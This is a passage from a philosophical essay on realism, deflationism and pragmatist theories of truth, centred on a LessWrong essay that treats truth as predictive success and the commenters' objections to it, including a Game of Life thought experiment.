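A deflationist can still be a realist, because realism about grains can be stated without mentioning truth. The realist holds that there either are grains or there are not, and that which of these is the case would be the same even if nobody had ever held an opinion about it. The schema neither implies this view nor counts against it, since an idealist could also accept the schema and think that grains depend on minds.

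For pragmatists, truth depends on what works. William James called it "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", and since different beliefs may suit different people, truth could vary between them. The LessWrong essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* presents a recent version. It objects that calling beliefs a map and reality the territory, as people on that forum often do, assumes an external reality before we have any way to judge what is true. It proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience.

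One commenter objected that a clock stopped at ten o'clock gives the right time to someone who happens to look at it at ten, but we wouldn't call it accurate. Another thought the proposal was still a correspondence theory, with experience in place of reality and successful prediction in place of correspondence. A third denied that it was simpler than realism, because it leaves the success of predictions unexplained rather than explaining it more simply.

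The longest exchange concerned the Game of Life, a simulated world of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. A commenter imagined two inhabitants, A and B. A says that a complete list of which squares are on exists, although no inhabitant could ever write it out. B calls this nonsense because A can't recite the list. Someone outside the simulation can see that A is right. The essay's writer first answered that A is right only by coincidence, but later granted that A could treat the list as a hypothesis and become almost certain of it as its predictions came true.

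That concession brings the writer close to realism. Most realists could agree with the essay's recommendation to infer an external world instead of assuming one. But A infers that the list exists, not merely that believing in it will help predict what A sees.

Another commenter asked what happens when incompatible claims predict the same experiences. The writer replied that this seems fine, since consistency is often but not always useful. By this standard, if the two hypotheses about space are empirically equivalent, "there are grains" and "there are no grains" are equally true. Vera and Otto could then both be right, but only because "true" would no longer mean that space is as they say it is.
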